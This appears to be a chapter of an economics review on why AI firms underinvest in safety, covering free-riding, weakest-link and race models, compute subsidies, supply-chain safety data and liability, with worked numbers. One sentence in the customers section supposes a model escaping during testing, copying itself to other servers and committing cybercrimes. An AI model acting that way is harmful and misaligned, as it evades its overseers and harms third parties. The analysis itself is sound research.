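At an effectiveness of 0.10, a firm with $100 billion at stake wants total safety spending, including its rival's, to be $6.9 billion. If the rival has already spent $4 billion, the firm adds $2.9 billion, and if the rival has spent all $6.9 billion, the firm adds nothing. Free-riding means using a rival's safety work in place of one's own.

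Two such firms will spend $6.9 billion between them, leaving a 10 percent risk. If they maximized their combined value, they would spend $13.9 billion and halve the risk. Now suppose A has $200 billion at stake and B still has $100 billion. A's own stake is enough to make it want total spending of $13.9 billion, so A pays for everything and B pays nothing. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that whenever each unit of effort has a constant cost, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort. Adding identical firms leaves total effort unchanged, although the amount that would be best for the group keeps growing.

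In Varian's model, total effort is never higher when one firm commits first than when both choose at once, and it may be lower. The firm that commits first may choose to do nothing, leaving the work to a rival that cares less about the result.

Very effective measures can also discourage a firm from contributing. If B has spent $5 billion, A will add to it only if effectiveness is between about 0.07 and 0.43. Below that range the measures are too weak to repay A's spending, and above it B's spending has already removed most of the risk.

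Firms have even more reason to wait for each other when anyone can copy a discovery, because only the most successful effort counts. Heal and Kunreuther describe firms that all want the same research problem solved, but would each prefer that another firm solve it unless solving it first brings a reward such as a patent.

### When the least safe firm sets the risk

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can try every model on the market and use the one that refuses least. If that model is capable enough, stronger safeguards at the other firms make no difference. The rule that risk depends only on the most dangerous firm also fits a danger that lies at some unknown level of capability, because the firm that goes furthest will reach it first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a closely related rule, under which the trailing firm adds no danger until it overtakes the leader.

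The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced this rule in 1983 in a study of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to that study, gives the formula

X = min xi

where xi is what person i contributes and X is the amount that everyone gets. Varian compares it to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

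A firm cannot free-ride under this rule, because spending less than the others lowers its own protection too. It also gains nothing by spending more than the least careful firm. With identical firms and an effectiveness of 0.10, any common level of spending from zero to $6.9 billion is therefore an equilibrium. The two firms would choose the highest of these levels if they maximized their combined value, which is why Hirshleifer found much less underprovision here than in the usual case, where contributions are summed.

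*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that when laboratory subjects moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding is least when the smallest contribution counts and greatest when only the largest does. Varian's theoretical analysis shows that when players move in turn, only the best equilibrium survives, because the first player knows that the second will match any level up to the one the second wants for itself.

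However, if firms differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the safety level for all of them, and a larger industry is more likely to contain a firm that cares very little about safety. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when participants don't know one another's costs. AI developers seldom know what a precaution would cost a competitor.

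### Polborn's model of reckless development

In Hirshleifer's setting, a careful firm loses only the money it spends on care. Polborn (2025) keeps the least-safe rule in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* and adds a contest in which each player's chance of a prize depends on how well it performs relative to its rivals.

Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A higher x means looser restrictions, which make the technology both more powerful and more dangerous. At some critical level it destroys everyone, but nobody knows where that level is. Polborn's historical example is the fear among physicists in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The probability of catastrophe is F(xmax), where xmax is the loosest choice anyone makes. If the players survive, player i wins with probability

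xi^α / (x1^α + … + xN^α)

where α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. A catastrophe costs every player 1, winning is worth πi, and losing is worth nothing. A player with π equal to 0.1 would accept one chance of catastrophe for every ten chances of winning.

A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival can loosen them to that rival's level without adding risk, because the rival's choice already determines the probability of catastrophe. Doing so also improves the player's chance of winning. All players therefore choose the same level in any equilibrium without random choices, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others.

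A shared level lasts only if nobody gains by going beyond it. The player who values winning most has the most to gain, so if that player is content to stay, everyone is. The most reckless player alone decides which levels can last. A level short of the maximum can do so only if

(N − 1)/N² · α·π/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

Here π is the value for the most reckless player, and ε(x) is the percentage fall in the probability of survival when restrictions loosen by 1 percent. The left side measures the temptation to seek an advantage, and the right side measures the added danger.

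Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, because if everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a player who keeps some only lowers its own chance of winning. If α is high enough, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe.

Polborn then asks how the number of players affects the safest equilibrium. If risk rises linearly with x, and π is 0.1 for the most reckless player, Polborn's formula with α at 3 gives a 6.7 percent probability of catastrophe for two players and 2.6 percent for ten. With α at 30, the figures are 42 and 21 percent. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but a player's own destruction is just as bad however many others die, so players have less reason to be reckless. Polborn proves that two players are the worst case whenever π is at most 1.

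One of these results weakens within Polborn's own framework if greater power costs money as well as adding danger. Players who care much less about winning may then stay less powerful than the rest.

### Which results depend on the least-safe rule

In Polborn's model, all players face the same hidden limit. If the danger came from each firm's own lapses instead, their risks would be independent. A player could then always make the world safer by tightening its own restrictions, and loosening them would add risk even if they stayed no looser than a rival's.

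In an example with Polborn's payoffs, a straight-line risk and α equal to 1, two players have π values of 0.1 and 0.05. Under the least-safe rule, both choose the same level, with a 2.3 percent risk at best. Under independent risks, the more reckless player accepts a risk of about 2.1 percent and the other about 1.1 percent, so the most reckless player no longer decides for everybody. Maximal recklessness is also no longer automatically an equilibrium, because a player whose rivals are all reckless can still remove its own part of the danger.

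The effect of the number of players also changes. The table uses a π of 0.1 for every player and adds the winner-only rule, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used in a 2016 model of an AI race.

| Players | Least-safe rule, safest equilibrium | Independent risks, each player's own risk | Independent risks, total | Winner-only rule, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
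| 3 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

Under independent risks, each player becomes more careful as rivals join, just as in Polborn's model, but total risk rises because more players can make a mistake. Gan finds a similar pattern when every lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. Labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. Polborn's suggestion that a diversity of developers need not harm safety is therefore much more reliable if AI's main danger is a limit common to all developers than if it is a series of separate accidents.

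A more decisive contest raises total risk by a similar proportion under all three rules. With two players, doubling α from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the risk, to 4.5 percent under the least-safe rule, 8.9 percent under independent risks and 8.3 percent if only the winner's safety matters.

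## What safety spending costs in lost market position

A firm that moves computing power from capability research to safety falls a little behind its rivals and is a little less likely to win whatever prize goes to the leader. The full cost of safety is its price plus the expected prize the firm gives up by falling behind.

Suppose two evenly matched firms compete for a prize of $200 billion. Each has an even chance of winning, so each has $100 billion at stake, as in the earlier examples. The baseline risk is again 20 percent, and for simplicity each firm counts only the risk from its own system. Suppose also that every billion dollars firm A spends on safety lowers its chance of winning by half a percentage point. Half a percent of $200 billion is $1 billion, but there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster would destroy the prize anyway, so the expected loss is $0.8 billion. Including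 the spending itself, the first billion dollars of safety costs A $1.8 billion.

If R is the prize, w the firm's chance of winning it and k the chance lost per unit of safety spending, the firm starts spending if

a · p0 · w · R > 1 + k · R · (1 − p0)

The left side is still what the first unit saves. The right side rises from 1 to 1.8, which raises the spending threshold from 0.05 to 0.09.

Between those two values, neither firm will spend on safety alone. Each would spend if it knew that its rival would match it, because the odds would then stay even and it would lose only the money it spent. At an effectiveness of 0.07, for example, the best amount for firms that match each other is $4.8 billion each. The table gives each firm's expected value in billions of dollars.

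| | B spends 4.8 | B spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 4.8 | A: 80.9, B: 80.9 | A: 76.8, B: 83.8 |
| A spends nothing | A: 83.8, B: 76.8 | A: 80, B: 80 |

The firms are in the same trap as the two firms in the opening example, which could each buy a safety measure for 6, but for a different reason. In that example, A's precautions protected B, and A had no reason to count that benefit. Here, B gains from A's precautions only because they make A fall behind.

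The loss of market position also reduces safety spending when effectiveness is above the threshold. At an effectiveness of 0.10, each firm would spend $6.9 billion if the other matched it, leaving a 10 percent risk. When the firms choose separately, each spends just under $1 billion, and the risk is about 18 percent.

### How decisive a small lead is

The half-point in the example was arbitrary. Economists derive such figures from a contest success function, a formula that turns the firms' relative performance into each firm's chance of winning. Polborn's formula, a common version, uses the ratio between the firms' performance. Its exponent, m, is the contest's decisiveness. At m = 0 the winner is random regardless of performance, and when m is large the better performer almost always wins. If the firms start with even odds and each billion dollars A spends on safety lowers its performance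 by 2 percent, m has a large effect on the spending threshold.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning lost per $1 billion | Full cost of the first $1 billion | Spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $1.0 billion | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 points | $1.8 billion | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.5 points | $3.4 billion | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5 points | $9.0 billion | 0.45 |

Another version, the logistic or logit form, uses the difference between the firms instead of the ratio. Gan applies it to the dates when labs finish, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. Under the ratio form, if performance means speed, a one-month lead helps far more in a three-month race than in a three-year race, whereas under the logistic form it helps equally in both.

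*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In the model, a lead is more decisive when there is less uncertainty about the technology. A country that races while the other pauses gains an advantage equal to the safety it gives up divided by the degree of uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty doubles the advantage. With no uncertainty, even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

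The cost of lost position also depends on how much of the market's value goes to the winner. If only $50 billion of the $200 billion went to the winner and the firms split the rest equally, each would still have $100 billion at stake. But the first $1 billion of safety spending would cost $1.2 billion in total instead of $1.8 billion, and the threshold would be 0.06.

Investors seem to expect large future growth from AI companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that in 2025 they valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. These multiples don't show how much of the expected growth depends on coming first.

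Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several ways an early lead can sustain itself. Users' prompts and corrections help a firm improve its model, which attracts more users. A lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers whose AI agent has learned their habits may find it hard to switch. But economists disagree about how long such leads last, according to RAND, a research institute. Some think rivals will invest and imitate until an early advantage erodes, and are unsure only how quickly. Others think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let a leader entrench itself permanently.

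A firm can even benefit from releasing later than its rival. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or to test it privately and release it later. The early firm gets a larger market share, but its release also reveals publicly whether its system is safe. Because the two systems rest on similar technology, the rival learns something about its own. When private testing is precise, the market-share advantage can push both firms to release too early. When testing is poor and the systems are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other release first, and fewer firms release than would be best for their joint profits. So waiting doesn't always hurt a firm, at least when a failure is visible and the firm can withdraw the product. Neither condition would hold in an irreversible catastrophe.

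### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is called enmity. When enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

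If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up, compared with 0.5 from letting the leader win. So the leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.4. The runner-up would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, and it gets 0.2 anyway by losing. In general the leader's safety is

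s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead, and it can afford full safety once Δ reaches e. In the example the leader wins and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, even though nobody overtakes it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh what a team could gain by skimping on safety. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

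| Probability of disaster | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

In every case the model covers, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the model's builders. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to take risks, while a team without this information must choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in.

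The result seems to depend on details of the model. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who find that revealing capabilities usually *reduces* risk. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which a team can almost guarantee a win by cutting corners on safety.

Lower enmity makes every version of the race safer, and sharing the prize is one way to lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by all firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the pledge covers half the profits, and the firms regard the donations as 20 percent as bad as a disaster because the money doesn't go exactly where they want. The effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and a firm leading by 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72.

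Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. But the pledge is difficult to enforce because, as they acknowledge, a firm that has just won a race for transformative AI may be powerful enough to ignore it.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, capability is a matter of luck. Jensen and colleagues let firms buy it with whatever computing power they don't spend on safety. Leaving out constants for each firm's productivity, the production functions are

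y = Xp^β

s = Xs^α / y^θ

where Xp and Xs are the compute a firm puts into performance and safety, y is its performance, and s is the odds against its causing a disaster. (Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 percent chance that it doesn't.) The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is the ratio form above with a decisiveness of 1.

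Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a firm doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of a safe outcome fall from 4 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, even though the firm uses twice as much compute on safety. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1. Safety falls when θ is above α/β and rises when θ is below it. For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

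Whether cheap chips are good or bad for safety depends on how much safety improves with compute, which researchers know little about. Jensen and colleagues point to evidence that safety improves with compute on some benchmarks, but note that there is far less research on this than on how performance improves. The scaling exponents may also change as models become more capable.

A government could instead make compute cheaper for one firm. A large enough subsidy brings the risk as close to zero as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored firm can devote as much as it wants to safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk when a more powerful system is much harder to make safe, because the firm uses some of the extra compute to improve performance while its rivals are still close enough to threaten it. The result for large subsidies assumes that the firm wants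 performance only to win. A firm that valued more powerful AI for its own sake would keep increasing performance after its rivals had given up.

Which firm the government helps also matters. In one example, one firm is twice as good at turning compute into performance, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. If θ is high, helping the stronger firm is better than helping the weaker one, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on the likely winner. At the highest values of θ, helping neither is better still. If θ is low and either firm can cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is better, because both firms are then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would only push the weaker one to invest less.

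Under many of the parameter values tested, subsidizing the firm that is less afraid of disaster is better than subsidizing the more fearful one. The less fearful firm responds more strongly to competition, so it cuts more corners when it is behind and relaxes more when it is ahead. The more fearful firm gives up less safety to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues solve the model numerically, so they could test each claim only at particular combinations of parameters. There may be exceptions at combinations they did not test.

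### Racing when winning is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that firms may race for AGI even when its expected value to the winner is negative. For example, suppose two firms are racing, and a successful AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it. The chance of disaster is 60 percent, and a disaster would set both firms back 100 no matter who caused it. The expected value of winning is then 40 − 60 = −20, while the expected value of losing to the rival is −60. Each firm would therefore rather build AGI than let the other build it, even though both would prefer that nobody did.

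Wioletta Dziuda, who co-developed the model, gives the same explanation in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Her coauthor Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that applied to every firm would relieve the pressure to keep pace.

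*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to the extreme case where the first to reach AGI gains decisive dominance over everyone else. In that case, the shared risk of catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. This is easiest to see when the danger is the same whoever wins, because a firm can't avoid it by staying out of the race. But if one firm is much more careful than another, the danger depends on who wins, and a firm that believes its rival is the more careful one has a reason to hold back.

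In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms reaches a critical level, the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns negative. In the small example, the payoff turns negative when the risk passes 50 percent.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives depends on the same cutoff in the number of firms. More resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can put them into safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Limiting access to chips could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Jensen and colleagues also find that more resources can raise or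 lower risk, but in their model the direction depends on the technology, through θ. A regulator deciding whether to restrict compute would need to know about both the number of firms and the technology.

### How much of the race comes from the contest

A lab could hurry because it wants profits sooner, because others bear much of the danger it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. Gan tries to separate these motives in a model of three labs during the takeoff period, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

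Each lab again puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research. Hazard comes from having a capable model in use, which adds some every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds some with each step up in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to danger at that level. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm of the longer exposure.

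Total compute doubles every six months, which limits how far a lab falls behind when it cuts research. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22. The prize for winning is half of the industry's total value, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three labs.

Consider one lab that delays by a month while the others don't. Waiting costs it 0.25 percent of its expected value, because later profits are worth less. Worse odds of winning the prize cost it another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. But the delay removes only a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three labs slowed down together. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. (Cumulative hazard adds up the monthly hazards. A total of 1.39,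 or 139 points, corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.)

Gan splits the 8.3 points into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard that a lab doesn't count, and 7.5 for the contest. If the labs chose one speed together to maximize their joint value, only the 0.25 points for discounting would remain.

The contest's share depends on what else is in the model, though the contest seems to explain nearly everything. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed, including its gain in the contest, were three times as large. If each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, the contest would add 2.5 points instead of 7.5.

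The same problem appears in Gan's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Racing labs face a 75 percent risk, compared with about 6 percent at the best common speed. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If the uncounted hazard is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology.

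| | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction a racing lab requires per month of delay | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Risk at the best common speed | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the uncounted hazard accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. Neither order of removing the two forces is the correct one, but if a regulator could remove only one of them, the relevant figures would be those for removing it first.

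Gan also infers the value of a head start rather than measuring it. The calibration assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then calculates how decisive the contest must be for them to choose that share. By this calculation, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 7.5 points are therefore the part that the other two forces don't explain, and would include any other motive for speed, such as a founder's ambition.

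If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to move labs past 50 percent research even without a contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, but these aren't for a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous.

The calculation is better evidence that decisiveness matters than of how much it matters. If the contest were half as decisive, labs would put 8 percent of their compute into research instead of 50 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk would rise to 81 percent.

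If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and a lab that slowed down would not lose market position. Gan shows that labs would then choose the same speed as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, so a faster lab would still have some advantage. Gan's model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals.

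### Why models disagree about the number of firms

In the $200 billion example, replacing one rival with nine equal ones raises the spending threshold from 0.09 to about 0.32, if each billion dollars of safety spending still reduces performance by 2 percent and the contest's decisiveness is 1. This is mainly because each firm now expects a tenth of the prize instead of half, but still pays the full cost of its own precautions. In most of the models above, more firms mean more risk. The exceptions are Polborn's model and one version of the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

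The disagreement with Polborn is over how much one firm can affect the risk. In Polborn's model, the most reckless firm adds the same risk no matter how many rivals it has.

In the main case, Gan makes the opposite assumption, that when all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard at that speed does not depend on how many labs there are, and each lab contributes an equal share. With more labs, each is responsible for less of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. For each month of delay, a lab therefore requires a larger hazard reduction, which rises from 5.0 points with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 and then 81 percent.

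If each new lab instead adds a fixed risk of its own, the risk from competition peaks at three labs and then declines. This is why labs in this case may do less capability research as their number grows, although total risk still rises.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model. They hold the industry's total resources fixed, so a new firm leaves less for the others. Gan instead assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power. A merger therefore creates a better-funded developer in their model, while in Gan's it removes a competitor and its computing power.

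In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whether adding teams raises or lowers the risk depends on what teams know about each other's capability. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, going from two teams to five lowered the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent in the table above. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When everyone's capability is public, the same change raised the risk from 9.7 to 22 percent, because with more teams the runner-up is usually closer to the leader.

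## Customers, liability and reputation as rewards for safety

Spending on safety can help a firm get ahead in an ordinary product market, although it makes a firm in a race fall behind. A travel agency would rather buy a chatbot that doesn't invent refund rules, and a bank may refuse an unreliable model at any price. So even a firm that ignores catastrophic risk can profit from safety, because it has fewer costly failures, attracts customers who pay for reliability, and has lower legal and insurance bills.

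These rewards lower the spending threshold. For the firm with $100 billion at stake and a baseline risk of 20 percent, at an effectiveness of 0.04, the first billion of safety spending saves only $0.8 billion, so the firm spends nothing. If that billion also brought in $0.3 billion of extra profit from customers, it would return $1.1 billion and the firm would start spending. The threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.035.

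### Who notices that a product is safer

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews economic research on dangerous products, which finds that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the less care firms tend to take. Published test results, outside certificates and a firm's reputation can all help, though reputation works less well when there are many firms or their products are similar.

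Customers also reward safety only when they are the ones harmed by its absence. Chatbots that state false company policies cost the businesses that deploy them money, so a developer that eliminated such errors would gain a large advantage. But a model might escape during testing, copy itself to other servers and commit cybercrimes. The victims may not be the developer's customers, in which case they can't punish it by switching to a competitor. They can only sue, which works if they can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay.

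Firms also share part of their reputation. An accident as notorious as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could hurt every AI developer. The firm that failed to prevent it would bear only some of that damage, so each firm has too little reason to protect the industry's reputation.

### A model provider and the firms it supplies

Tsoy models a supply chain in which competing firms license a language model from a provider. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. The model lowers their costs, but its mistakes are expensive. If it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the firms can make such mistakes rarer by paying for safety data and training the model on it.

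The provider first decides how much safety data to buy, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. The firms then add safety data of their own before choosing how much to sell. In the main version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still gains from safety because firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

A firm's accident cost per unit sold is

b/D^β

where D is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, counting the provider's contribution. The model starts with one unit's worth of safety, so b is the accident cost before anyone buys more. The exponent β measures how easily the model learns from safety data. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost, but if β is 0.1, doubling it cuts the cost by only 7 percent.

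Each firm adds data until one more unit saves only what it costs, which happens at

D = (β · b · S/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the price of a unit of data, and S is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its own cost per unit sold.

S is large when firms compete closely. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The firm gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products, with β equal to 1. It sets the amount of safety data that each of two competing firms would choose at 100.

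| Number of firms | Each firm's choice | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and customers' gains combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Firms always spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, and the gap widens as the number of firms grows. But each firm spends less as rivals join, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Firms in a more competitive market can therefore spend more than is best for industry profit and still sell products that are less safe than those in a less competitive market. The last column includes what customers gain from the product, but not the harm that accidents do to them.

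The provider may instead invest too little. Suppose it supplies ten firms, and n units of its general-purpose data are worth only √n units to each firm. If everyone pays the same price for data, the industry's profit is highest when the provider has 25 units, which are worth 5 to each firm. But a provider with half the bargaining power captures only half of what its data saves the firms, so it stops at about 6 units, worth 2.5 to each. This assumes a flat subscription; if the provider charges by usage, it invests even less. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more data, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest.

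In this example, the shortfall wastes money without making the products less safe. A firm that wants 10 units in total buys 7.5 itself instead of 5. The provider's choice affects the final product's safety only when the provider supplies so much data that the firms add none.

### When accidents are cheap or safety is hard to learn

The firms buy no safety data of their own unless

β · b · S > λ

This is the same spending threshold as before. The product b · S is roughly what accidents would cost the firm if nobody bought any safety data, and β corresponds to effectiveness.

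Suppose accidents would cost a firm 100 times the price of a unit of data. If β is 0.01 or less, the firm buys no data. It wants 8.1 units in total when β is 0.1, 13.6 when β is 0.5 and 5.8 when β is 2, so spending again rises and then falls as safety becomes easier to achieve. If accidents cost the firm a tenth as much, it buys data only when β is above 0.1.

The provider may still invest when the firms don't, because its work helps all of them. With ten firms and the assumptions above, the provider gains 2.5 times as much from its first unit of safety data as a single firm would from buying a unit for itself. If the provider's gain is still less than the price, nobody buys any.

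Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data reduces in a predictable way. We should not expect firms to overspend on preventing catastrophes too. The travel agencies overspend because each pays for its own accidents and wins customers by avoiding them. A developer would bear only a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe, and customers may never know that it prevented one.

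### How a weak safety rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety, whether it applies to the provider's AI model or to the finished products. A standard for finished products changes nothing if firms already exceed it. A stricter one makes the products safer but lowers profits, and may lead firms to stop using the AI model. A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's profit because it makes up part of the provider's shortfall in safety.

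Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, one company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose AI system, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Each invests in performance and safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the generalist's system, the finished product or both.

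A simplified example that considers only safety shows how a weak rule can do harm. Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Adding s points costs a company $(s²/100) million, so each further point costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 25 points. The finished product has 50 points of safety, and each company earns $18.75 million after costs.

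Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 40, below its current level of 50. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must bring the product up to 40 anyway. The rule therefore reduces safety to 40 and revenue to $40 million. The generalist keeps half the revenue and has no safety costs, so it earns $20 million. The specialist pays $16 million to add all 40 points and earns only $4 million.

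| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for finished product | Final safety | Generalist earns ($ million) | Specialist earns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| none | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

In the last row, the regulator sets a high standard for both companies, and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each wants the other to invest more, but without the rule neither could count on it.

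Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire whenever costs are quadratic, as in the example, and unregulated companies would invest in both safety and performance. Any interference between safety and performance work must also be weak. A rule backfires only if its standard for the finished product is no higher than the level the product would have reached anyway. A rule that applies to the generalist alone doesn't backfire.

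Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. The example shows the difference in costs. The unregulated specialist adds 25 points regardless of how much the generalist adds, so if the generalist does less, the finished product is less safe and both lose revenue. Under a weak rule, the specialist must fill the gap, so the generalist can do less without losing that revenue. In Tsoy's model, the firms fill the gap even without a rule, since each wants a certain total and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. A weak rule therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to others.

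Bargaining also matters, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing. The firms will pay it less if it leaves them more work. The generalist in the example, by contrast, keeps half the revenue however much work it leaves to the specialist.

Which model is more realistic probably depends on the kind of safety work. If both companies train the AI on similar examples, the specialist gains less from adding more when the generalist has already done a lot, as Tsoy assumes. If the specialist's work is different, such as having doctors check a medical product's answers, it may add about as much safety whatever the generalist did. A regulator who can't tell which case applies would be safer setting a standard for the general-purpose model as well.

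### Liability that stops at a firm's assets

It may matter little which company in a supply chain is legally liable. Tsoy shows that if a regulator moved part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider would charge higher fees and safety would not change. This result assumes that whichever company is liable can pay.

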